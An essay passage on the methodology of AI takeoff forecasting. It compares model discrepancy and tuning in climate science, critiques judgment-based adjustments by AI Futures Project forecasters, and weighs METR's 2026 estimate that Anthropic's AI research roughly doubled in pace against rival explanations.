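Only outside knowledge can settle the division. For the machine, O'Hagan adds what an engineer would know about friction: the gap is zero at zero effort, begins flat and becomes more negative as effort rises. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recover the true parameter only when they make realistic assumptions of this kind. Forecasting beyond the data is harder, because the modeller also has to know how the gap behaves there.

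Newer methods still need prior knowledge, but in a different form. Li and Xiong (2026), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Experiments and Extrapolation*, split the discrepancy into a part that remains at the true parameter value and a part that comes from using the wrong one. To make the parameter identifiable, the modeller must specify the average of the first part over chosen regions of the data, with zero as the default. The method accurately predicted how mirrors for chipmaking machines behave at temperatures far above those in the data. Takeoff modellers would find these averages harder to supply, and using the default of zero would mean assuming that their model is right on average.

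Modelers do know something about how the gap between a model and reality changes. A model calibrated to the present has almost no gap today. If compute is a bottleneck, research effort should fall further below the Cobb–Douglas prediction as more AI researchers share a fixed number of chips. A CES function with a negative ρ includes this bottleneck. Its difference from Cobb–Douglas is hard to see in past data but large during takeoff.

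### Tuning climate models

Climate scientists also have to adjust parameters in models they know to be incomplete. Clouds, for example, are too small for global models to simulate directly, so the models represent them with simplified formulas whose parameters modellers can set only roughly. Because clouds reflect sunlight and trap heat, small changes to these parameters alter the energy balance of the whole simulated planet. *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed modelling groups and found that they have fairly similar priorities and mainly adjust cloud parameters until the flows of radiation look right. The paper recommends that the groups document this tuning more systematically and consider it when comparing models.

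Schmidt, Bader and colleagues (2017) explain in *Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* that someone who doesn't know a model's tuning targets may mistake a fit for a successful prediction, or dismiss a real prediction as a fit. Epoch AI calibrated GATE so that software efficiency starts out growing at 70% a year, so matching that figure is not evidence for the model. Likewise, the AIFM's match to the time-horizon trend up to its calibration date is not evidence for it, but its accuracy after that date counts for or against it.

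### The hot models

Climate models also provide a recent example of a whole ensemble moving in the wrong direction. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes a range for climate sensitivity, the models' most important output. For decades the models agreed closely with that range, but the latest generation, CMIP6, does not. The table combines figures from *Hot models and assessed warming*, by Schmidt and Hausfather, with the IPCC's 2021 assessment.

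| Source | Climate sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Models before CMIP6 | 2 to 4.7 °C |
| Earlier IPCC assessments | 1.5 to 4.5 °C or 2 to 4.5 °C |
| CMIP6 models | about 30% of them above 4.7 °C |
| IPCC assessment, 2021 | likely 2.5 to 4 °C, best estimate 3 °C |

About a fifth of the new climate models give 5 °C or more of warming for a doubling of CO₂, and the CMIP6 average matches past temperatures poorly. Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues (2022) explain in *Climate simulations* that the new models treat ice, water and clouds in more sophisticated ways and include more physical processes. They expect models to converge as realism improves, but in the meantime an improvement to one part can make the whole model too sensitive. Adding detail to a takeoff model could make it worse in the same way.

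The IPCC judged the hottest climate models likely to be too hot, so it could no longer treat every model as equally plausible. If seven models in ten had a sensitivity of 3 °C and the other three had 5 °C, a simple average would be 3.6 °C, however strong the evidence against the three. The IPCC instead estimated future warming from several kinds of evidence. ISIMIP (2022), a project that compares models of climate impacts, lists these as ancient climates, measured surface temperatures and ocean heat, and models of individual physical processes.

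Researchers who use climate models for other purposes can still inherit the error. Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem* describes a study that projected a mass extinction in the oceans from a simulation with about 18 °C of warming by 2300, a level scientists consider extremely unlikely. A policy analyst who averages several published takeoff models runs the same risk.

Takeoff forecasters have much less to compare their models with. The AI Futures Project considers several other methods for forecasting timelines. AI companies' revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and growing about fourfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, by the end of 2031. Forecasting markets gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030. A 2023 survey of AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at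 every task and 2116 for machines that can fully automate every occupation, though the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. These methods are much less precise than measurements of ocean heat, and none of them estimates takeoff speed.

### How takeoff forecasters adjust their models

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project publish their model's results, then adjust them by judgment to produce what they call all-things-considered forecasts. In effect, each forecaster adds an informal discrepancy term. The table lists the main adjustments.

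| Forecaster and date | Forecast | Model | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | Median date of the Automated Coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | 90th percentile of that date | 2062 | 2085 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated Coder to superintelligence in under 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | The same in under 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2030 | 70% | 60% |
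| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder by January 2035 | nearly 90% | 80% |

Lifland moved the median date by about a year and a half, mostly because of unknown errors in the model and the possibility that a shortage of training data would slow progress. The AIFM assumes that data improve in proportion to algorithms. The AIFM had just moved the date from the group's earlier model by five years, and Lifland justified the smaller shift by noting that the new model was better tested.

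For takeoff, Lifland adjusted in the opposite direction. The AIFM leaves out AI that designs chips, builds them or speeds up the rest of the economy, all of which would help a stalled takeoff continue. It also leaves out the possibility that a company with a huge AI workforce would choose research that needs few chips. Lifland thought that unknown errors probably made the model's takeoffs too fast, but that these omissions mattered more.

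Kokotajlo kept the December model's median but widened the forecast in both directions, giving a 9% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that it would still not exist in 2050. Kokotajlo assumed that the model's forecast was equally likely to be too early or too late, whereas Lifland assumed that it was off in a particular direction.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* contains the most explicit adjustment. For each simulated takeoff, Halstead drew a maximum length at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. This stands in for the omitted automation of chip research. To allow for unknown steps that no one can speed up, Halstead also raised a quarter of the takeoffs to at least six months if they were shorter. Before a final reweighting to match Halstead's dates for the Automated Coder, these rules have simple effects:

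- **Under six months:** the probability falls by a quarter.
- **Over two years:** it falls by a quarter.
- **Over five years:** it falls by half.
- **Over ten years:** it falls by three-quarters.

One reason for the rules is Halstead's claim that accounting for automated chip research would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely, but the rules only halve the probability of such takeoffs. If the model gave them a 40% chance, they would still have a 20% chance after the adjustment.

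The cut from 70% to 60% is harder to assess. A critic could restate it as a mixture:

adjusted forecast = (1 − w) × model + w × alternative

where w is the probability that the model is wrong and the alternative is the forecast in that case. At w = 25%, Halstead's two numbers imply an alternative with about a 30% chance of the Automated Coder by 2030 and 50% by 2035. At w = 50%, they imply 50% and 70%. Someone who disagrees with Halstead could then argue about either w or the alternative.

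The forecasters were right to publish the original number next to the adjusted one, name most of their reasons, and let the adjustment point in different directions for timelines and takeoff. Lifland also published a list of other adjustments he had considered. O'Hagan's examples suggest that a discrepancy term is best used for known omissions, such as automated chip research, because the direction of their effect is fairly clear. Modellers can sometimes calculate the size of the effect too. The FTM already simulates hardware research, so a modeller could run it with and without automation of that research and use the difference instead of a guess.

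Allowances for unknown errors are much weaker. In Lifland's experience, making the earlier model's dates later had been right, and he took this as a reason to do so again. One success is little evidence about the direction of the next model's errors. By November 2026, after AI had sped up research more than the model allowed for, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that even the superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone than the Automated Coder, would arrive in 2027. If this is right, the December adjustment made the model's forecast worse. A forecaster who knows only that the model is probably wrong should widen the range, as Kokotajlo did, and move the median only if there is reason to think the model's dates are too early or too late.

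An outsider also can't check whether an adjustment counts something twice. Halstead considered the possibility that AI's poor judgment would hold back coding, then noted that the measured uplift should already reflect this. The same people choose the model's inputs and correct its outputs, so a general feeling that progress will be slower can affect both. Double counting would be easier to detect if they wrote down each reason for an adjustment, and the size of that adjustment, before running the model.

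### Are the numbers worth publishing?

The economist Robert Pindyck thinks some models are too weak to be worth adjusting. His 2013 paper *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* answers the question in its title with "very little". He argued that modellers of the climate and economy choose important inputs such as the discount rate arbitrarily, that their equations for climate damage have no basis in theory or data, and that their models give no information about catastrophe, which matters most for policy. In his view the numbers give a false impression of precision.

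All three objections also apply to takeoff models. The values chosen for the effective compute gap and the required time horizon are close to arbitrary, the equations for superhuman research taste extend far beyond any data, and a model of research progress doesn't cover what superintelligent AI would do. FUND's unusually low estimates of climate damage show how much one extrapolated equation can affect a model's results.

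John Weyant, who has long organised comparisons of these climate models, defended them in 2017 for the insights they give into how the parts of the problem fit together. The AI Futures Project makes a related argument for takeoff models, that forecasters have to weigh many considerations anyway and a model lets them do it openly instead of in their heads. Its own models support this, because people could examine them in ways they could not examine an intuition. Public code allowed titotal to find errors in the AI 2027 model, and the group could later trace a five-year change in its forecast dates to four causes.

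Pindyck's charge of false precision still applies to how people report the results. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society*, a 2020 manifesto in *Nature* by Andrea Saltelli and colleagues, asks modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, match a model to its purpose, consider how a number might be misused, and admit what they don't know. A takeoff forecast can meet much of this in a few lines that give the model's output, the adjusted view beside it, the reason for each adjustment, and the conditions that both assume. The AI Futures Project now reports model outputs and adjusted forecasts in separate rows, and states that its forecasts assume progress as fast as technically feasible. A headline that omits this condition misrepresents a conditional estimate as a prediction of what will happen.

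### A six-week delay worth two or three days

Policy estimates need the same care. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while other research continued. The next day, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's modelling found this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which he thought was slightly too low.

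Lifland also estimated the effect of making a company wait before it uses each new model for its own research. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about 2 months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland described both figures as medians of wide distributions and noted the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

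Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, got a similar result for superintelligence. They explain that researchers lose little by waiting because they keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Their agreement with Lifland is little evidence that the estimates are right, because both used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. The post states this clearly, but its title gives a figure exact to the day and doesn't mention a model.

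A delay can be much easier to estimate than a date, because errors that affect both the run with the policy and the run without it cancel. If a milestone's date has a standard deviation of 12 months in each case, and the two dates have a correlation of 0.999, the standard deviation of the difference is

12 × √(2 × (1 − 0.999)) ≈ 0.5 months

or about 16 days. Modellers can get this benefit by running both versions with the same random draws and subtracting one date from the other in each pair. But even in this favourable example, the spread is several times larger than 2 to 3 days. A median of that size therefore needs an interval beside it, calculated from paired runs.

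The interval would still leave out any error in how the model represents the policy. The figure of 2 to 3 days implies that the company makes up more than nine-tenths of the lost six weeks, so it depends heavily on how much progress comes from starting large training runs and how much from other research. An error in that split would distort the estimate most, and drawing other values for r or ρ would not reveal it. The AI Futures Project began simulating training runs explicitly only in August 2026, so this part of the model has had little testing. A useful check would be to vary how much of the software progress made during the delay can go into the postponed run, and report the result for each case.

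The effect of the delay can also be limited without the model. If Anthropic recovered none of the lost time, everything afterwards would happen about six weeks later, so a single six-week delay cannot postpone dangerous capabilities by much more than that unless it prompts further delays or persuades other companies to slow down. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and six weeks is about 12% of one year. The delay therefore gains little time whether it postpones dangerous capabilities by 3 days or 40. A report that gave the estimate, its interval and this limit would let readers see which of its claims depend on the model.

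## Testing the model against new data

Adjusting a model by judgment does not replace checking its forecasts against data its developers did not use. Those data can be past data that the modeller set aside or data from after the forecast. Until November 2026, takeoff modellers had very little data of either kind about takeoff itself.

### Backtesting

Backtesting means running a model with only the information available at some past date and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. A modeller could enter the AIFM's inputs as they stood in January 2023 and check the time horizons it gives for 2024 and 2025. A fair test needs the data as people knew them then, and METR has since revised some past horizons by up to 20%. It also needs equations written without knowledge of the outcome. The AIFM doesn't meet this condition, because its developers wrote its equations in 2025, after seeing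 METR's graph.

Even a fair backtest would provide little evidence about takeoff, because AI did little AI research before 2025. In January 2025 it wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code. If AI assistance had made progress 5% faster throughout 2024, AI would have ended the year about 18 days ahead of where human research alone would have taken it. METR's interval for the time horizon of a single AI model, Opus 4.6, spans more than a year of progress, so a backtest could not detect an 18-day lead, and takeoff models with r = 0.5 and r = 2 would both pass.

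A backtest can check how well a model projects its inputs. For example, the FTM's original settings greatly underestimated the growth of effective compute, but finding that error does not test the model's takeoff equations.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario attached dates to its predictions, so its developers could grade them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave each quantity a pace multiplier, where 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. Overall, the quantities moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025. By July 2026, with more data, the figure was closer to 75%.

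| Quantity | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the graph shown to readers | pace of 1 | 0.66 |
| 80% time horizon, against a real run of the April 2025 model | pace of 1 | 1.04 |

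The last two rows differ because the graph contained an error, which titotal's critique helped expose. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that if they had used the AIFM in April 2025, the multiplier for the time horizon would have been between the two. This is a rough backtest of the AIFM, but the model's developers had already seen the 2025 results.

In the scenario, takeoff takes up all of 2027. At 65% of that pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from August 2027 to December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff, so their 65% estimate is later, from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

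All these dates assume that reality follows the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. The overall grade also combines quantities that vary greatly in their importance to takeoff. A company's valuation, for example, is almost no evidence of whether AI can speed up research. AI's speed-up of software research matters most. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put it behind schedule, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of the speed-up in early 2025. Nine months later, their group calculated that it was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecaster who had postponed the whole takeoff because of the 65% grade would have been wrong about the speed-up that drives it.

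Surveys have asked larger groups for forecasts and scored them afterwards. Epoch AI compared median survey forecasts for 2025 with the best scores AI achieved. The forecasts were almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40% forecast, 40.7% actual), and too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks (60% forecast, 72.6% actual). They were 20 points too low on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Over a longer period, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that almost everyone had expected slower progress than occurred in the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

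These scores show that expert forecasts of AI benchmarks a year ahead are often accurate but sometimes 20 points off. They don't measure the accuracy of forecasts for the period after AI takes over research.

### Scoring many forecasts on the same outcomes

Epidemiologists have a much better test of their models. During the COVID-19 pandemic, more than 90 research groups sent predictions to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected them every week in a common format. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) scored 27 of the models on weekly deaths between April 2020 and October 2021. Two-thirds of them beat a naive baseline. The most consistently accurate forecast was an ensemble that combined the groups' predictions. Forecasts made 20 weeks ahead had errors three to five times as large as those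 made one week ahead.

The scores reward a forecast for being narrow and penalise it for missing. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, if it falls outside)

and lower is better. The Hub averaged such scores over several intervals. To see how the rule works, suppose one forecaster gives an 80% interval of 1.05 to 1.35 for how much AI speeds up progress, and another gives 1.0 to 2.5. If the answer is 1.2, the narrow forecast scores 0.3 and the wide one 1.5. If the answer is 1.7, the narrow forecast scores 3.8 and the wide one still scores 1.5. A single outcome can't show which forecaster is better. With a new count of deaths every week in every state, luck soon averages out.

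The Hub could work because every group forecast the same quantity, submitted its numbers before the outcome, and accepted the same official counts as the answer. The outcomes also arrived within weeks. Takeoff, by contrast, happens at most once, and modellers disagree about when it starts and ends. But they could still use much of the Hub's method to forecast near-term quantities, such as the best benchmark score or a company's experiment compute six months from now. Several models could forecast the same quantities, alongside a baseline that extends the current trend.

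The AI Futures Project had already done part of this. In August 2026 it published full probability distributions from the AIFM, including one for the speed of AI research in later months. That made it possible to test the model in November.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an outside estimate of how much faster Anthropic had become at improving its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis. It did not have unrestricted access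 to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one trend for March 2024 to October 2025 and another for the period since. The second was 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Because the index relies on well-specified tasks, METR concluded only that progress on such tasks was about twice as fast as before, and said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

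When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its progress since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do, in which case the estimate from Anthropic's models alone would be the better guide.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

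Outsiders cannot check that guess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could reveal that redactions had occurred and list the important evidence it could not discuss. It also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Seeing all of it might therefore not settle the question.

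The exact speedup matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that makes progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In a public report in August, the company said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version had a central estimate just under 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. A modeller using a company's published figures should ask whether rounding them up or down has consequences for the company.

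### The AIFM's miss

If AI accounts for 80% of an excess of 0.9, it speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues used that figure to test the AIFM. In the model's forecast, which was less than three months old, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 in November 2026 was below 4%, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which give the earliest dates.

The size of the miss depends on which of METR's figures is right:

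| Total pace relative to 2024–2025 | Where the figure comes from | Speed-up from AI, at 80% of the excess |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Lowest of METR's alternative analyses | 1.08 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers | 1.32 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 1.72 |
| 2.9 | Highest of METR's alternative analyses | 2.52 |

An AI contribution of 1.32 would be close to what some well-informed people had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. The case that the AIFM failed therefore depends on preferring Anthropic's own index to the combined data from all developers.

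Lifland and colleagues accepted the higher figure and estimated when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive. This is AI for which a company would sooner dismiss all its human researchers than go without it. They used several methods:

| Method | Date of the SAR |
|---|---|
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of AI's effect on their work, extended exponentially | mid-2028 |
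| Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated research tasks | late 2027 |
| Rising uplift for each point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| A toy model by Davidson, assuming a software intelligence explosion | some time in 2027 |
| AIFM, keeping only runs with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most aggressive of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which they call TED-AI, before 2028.

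The agreement between the methods is weaker than it looks, because most of them start from Anthropic's recent record. If something temporary accelerated Anthropic's progress in 2026, nearly every date in the table is too early. The first method has the advantage that it does not depend on further acceleration from automation, only on the recent pace continuing, whatever caused it.

### Filtering the runs

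To get the February date, Lifland and colleagues left the AIFM's equations and parameter distributions unchanged and discarded every simulation that did not match METR's estimate. This is a simple form of Bayesian updating, in which

probability of a run after the data ∝ probability before × probability of the data given that run

The filter sets the last factor to 1 for runs that match and 0 for the rest. Each remaining run has parameter values that produced a large speed-up by November, and the modeller bases the forecast on those values. In the typical remaining run, AI in September 2026 already had the research taste of a median human researcher.

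A filter can keep runs with odd histories. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. Runs that passed the first filter alone had usually been accelerating even faster than a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months. The first filter had therefore favoured runs that happened to be accelerating rapidly at the time, and one additional data point removed many of them. Modellers who filter runs should match the whole recent path where possible.

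The forecast is also noisy when few runs survive. If 4% survive, 10,000 runs leave 400, but 1,000 runs leave only 40. If the outcomes are roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 12 months, the median of 40 has a standard error of about 2.4 months, and a second filter could leave only a handful of runs. Running more simulations fixes the noise, but the surviving runs still come from the edges of the parameter ranges. Modellers rarely think hard about these edges, even though the edges determine the whole forecast after a surprise.

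A strict filter also treats METR's rough estimate as exact. A modeller can instead weight each run by the probability that METR would have reported 1.7 if that run were true. In the table's invented example, only a few percent of runs had a speed-up of at least 1.7.

| Speed-up in the run | Share of runs before | Relative weight | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.2 | 60% | 0.05 | 12% |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 30% | 0.4 | 50% |
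| 1.5 to 1.9 | 8% | 1 | 33% |
| Above 1.9 | 2% | 0.6 | 5% |

A strict filter would keep only runs with a speed-up between 1.5 and 1.9. A softer weighting would give half of the total weight to runs with a smaller speed-up, because those runs were much more common to begin with and METR's error margin is wide. The forecast would then shift less towards 2027 than under the strict filter.

Neither version allows for the possibility that the equations are wrong, the gap that a discrepancy term is meant to cover. Suppose a forecaster had given this a 10% chance, and thought that a speed-up of 1.7 was 30% likely if the equations were wrong and 4% likely if they were right. After the observation, the chance that they are wrong is

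0.1 × 0.3 / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.04) ≈ 45%

The answer changes with the assumptions:

| Prior chance that the equations are wrong | Probability of the data if wrong | Probability if right | Chance of being wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 4% | 45% |
| 5% | 30% | 4% | 28% |
| 30% | 30% | 4% | 76% |
| 10% | 10% | 4% | 22% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 77% |

The last row matters for forecasters with slower versions of the model, which gave the observation a probability below 4%. The second column is hard to estimate because it covers every model nobody has written. But under most of these assumptions, the forecaster should put at least a quarter of the weight on something other than the filtered runs. The AIFM implies February 2027 if its equations are right and METR's number is exact, but both conditions are doubtful. Lifland and colleagues did not adopt that date as their own forecast.

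They also looked for the cause of the miss in both the parameters and the equations, but could not reach strong conclusions. One of their leading candidates is that the AIFM underestimated how much AI close to the Automated Coder speeds up coding. The AIFM had assumed much smaller speed-ups at that stage than the group's previous model, and METR's result suggests that part of that correction went too far.

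A modeller could fix this mismatch by changing a parameter, such as how strongly the remaining human tasks hold back the automated ones, or by replacing the CES treatment of coding tasks, which Halstead had doubted from the start. Both changes could reproduce a speed-up of 1.7 in November and still give different forecasts for 2027. For example, if easier substitution between coding tasks explains the surprise, the speed-up before full automation is larger but the remaining gain at full automation is smaller. More months of data would help more in choosing between the changes than a closer fit to this one estimate.

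### Experiment compute and staff reports

Even if progress did double in speed, AI may have contributed less than METR guessed. Judging this first requires working out how much AI would have to help researchers, which Cotra (2026) does in stages in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

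1. **From overall progress to software.** AI capability grows through training compute as well as software. If compute growth stays on trend and software normally supplies half to two-thirds of progress, software must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. **From software to labour.** If labour and experiment compute matter equally under Cobb–Douglas, and experiment compute stays on trend, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
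3. **Harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so sustaining it requires still more labour. Cotra's rough answer is 10 times.

Anthropic's staff had reported in informal Slack polls that AI made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this match surprisingly good.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first published an explanation of METR's report that largely supported it, but changed position in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. Under a Cobb–Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, doubling experiment compute relative to trend speeds up software progress by a factor of √2, or 41%. If software supplies half of all progress, total progress speeds up by about 21%. Tadepalli gets a similar figure, 24%, using a model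 by Greenblatt. With experiment compute doubled, a threefold software speed-up in Cotra's second step would need 4.5 times as much labour instead of 9 times.

Tadepalli also thinks this is probably what happened, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. That argument is convincing, but it makes the two causes harder to separate. If Anthropic bought or reassigned chips because AI had made researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused some of the gain. For a forecast, it matters more whether the supply of extra chips can keep growing. A company can double the share of its chips used for experiments only a few times before it has none left to reassign.

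The polls themselves are the weakest part of the evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* treats a fourfold speed-up as equal to giving every employee four working hours for each real hour, with no AI. According to Tadepalli, a sevenfold speed-up, the figure from the earlier explanation, would imply that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, to losing its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would accept either trade. The 98% figure matches a rule in which output rises with the square root of headcount, because cutting staff to 1 in 49 then divides output by 7. By the same rule, losing the 12-fold speed-up in the polls would be as bad as losing more than 99% of the staff.

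OpenAI asked its own researchers about such trades. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the square-root rule, the first answer implies a speed-up of 1/√0.6, or about 1.3. Tadepalli calculates that this raises the overall pace by only 10–12%, but expects the true effect to be somewhat higher.

The trade-off question is better than a poll that asks for a multiple, because people have to name what they would give up. But OpenAI's answers leave out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, after the start of METR's fast period, so the survey misses some of the relevant gain. The survey also covers a different company. These differences can't easily explain a gap as wide as 1.3 to 12, and a survey at Anthropic with OpenAI's wording would be a simple way to narrow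 it.

Tadepalli's other evidence is Google DeepMind, which recently returned to the top of the benchmarks after many observers had dismissed it. If better internal AI were the main source of progress, a company with weaker internal AI should have fallen further behind. Tadepalli concedes that DeepMind's unreleased models may still trail those of its competitors. DeepMind could also have caught up because it has many chips, which would fit the argument about compute.

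### A jump or a steeper trend

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic's Mythos models, a new and larger class, caused a one-time jump in the index that looks like a steeper slope. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step with the same pace before and after it. Unreleased models don't fit this pattern, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

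dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with both a jump and a change of slope. With a jump at Mythos, the new slope was 1.63 times the old one, and starting the faster period ten weeks after the first Mythos model gave 1.69. These fits match the data quite well, so the jump probably explains part of the acceleration but not all of it. dprkay's own hypothesis is that progress is now about twice as fast as before, but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026. dprkay also warns that benchmark designers react to AI progress and developers react to benchmarks, which may make the index look smoother than the underlying capability.

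The blogger nostalgebraist reads the jump as a late gain from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Developers can expand this stage quickly by moving compute from other stages, so this explanation could hold even if total training compute did not grow any faster. This source of gains would also be limited. A company that raises reinforcement learning from 10% to 50% of its training compute increases it fivefold, but can then at most double it by moving more compute. dprkay suspects that the share is already too high to double again.

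METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning, so it presumably took some account of this in its guess of 80%. One researcher in its report favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted it. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of those two considered it the biggest factor.

### From automated research to superintelligence

Tadepalli's broadest objection would stand even if METR's estimate were exactly right. The assessment covers AI's effect on AI research and contains no evidence about how easily a superhuman AI researcher could produce AI that outperforms experts in every other field. People who expect slow progress often think this step needs data from outside AI companies, which faster research cannot supply. In the AIFM, the step is one more milestone on the same scale of research progress, so a faster trend makes both kinds of AI arrive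 sooner.

The model's second step, from the SAR to TED-AI, depends on a choice of equation that filtering on research speed cannot test. METR's result should therefore change the SAR forecast more than the TED-AI forecast. Someone who thought before November that the model had a 30% chance of being wrong about the second step has no reason to lower that estimate now.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should become shorter but puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected case, and thinks many of the large updates made up for evidence people should have taken seriously months earlier. Likewise, if earlier system cards and staff reports already pointed to a speed-up of 1.5 or more, the new data looked surprising under the AIFM partly because its inputs were too cautious.

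### Observations that would separate the explanations

The next models will give the first useful evidence. According to dprkay's graphs, the recent trend on Anthropic's index is about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15. The table shows the six-month gain under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Pace relative to 2024–2025 | Points gained in six months |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off gain ends | 1 | 8 |
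| The recent pace continues | 1.9 | 15 |
| AI speeds up research further | 3 | 23 |

Two versions of the same model can differ by 1.6 or 1.7 points, so half a year should be enough to tell these outcomes apart if Anthropic keeps the index unchanged and publishes the scores. A return to the old pace would support the explanations based on reinforcement learning or a new model class, while a further rise would be hard to explain with either.

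The pace alone cannot separate the effect of AI assistance from that of experiment compute, because both could keep growing. To separate them, METR or another outsider would need to know Anthropic's yearly growth in experiment compute before and after October 2025. If that growth stayed on trend, Tadepalli's main alternative fails. If it doubled relative to trend, the estimate of AI's contribution should fall. A company could also remove the newest AI from randomly chosen teams for a few weeks and compare their results with those of other teams, though short trials would miss slower effects on research taste.

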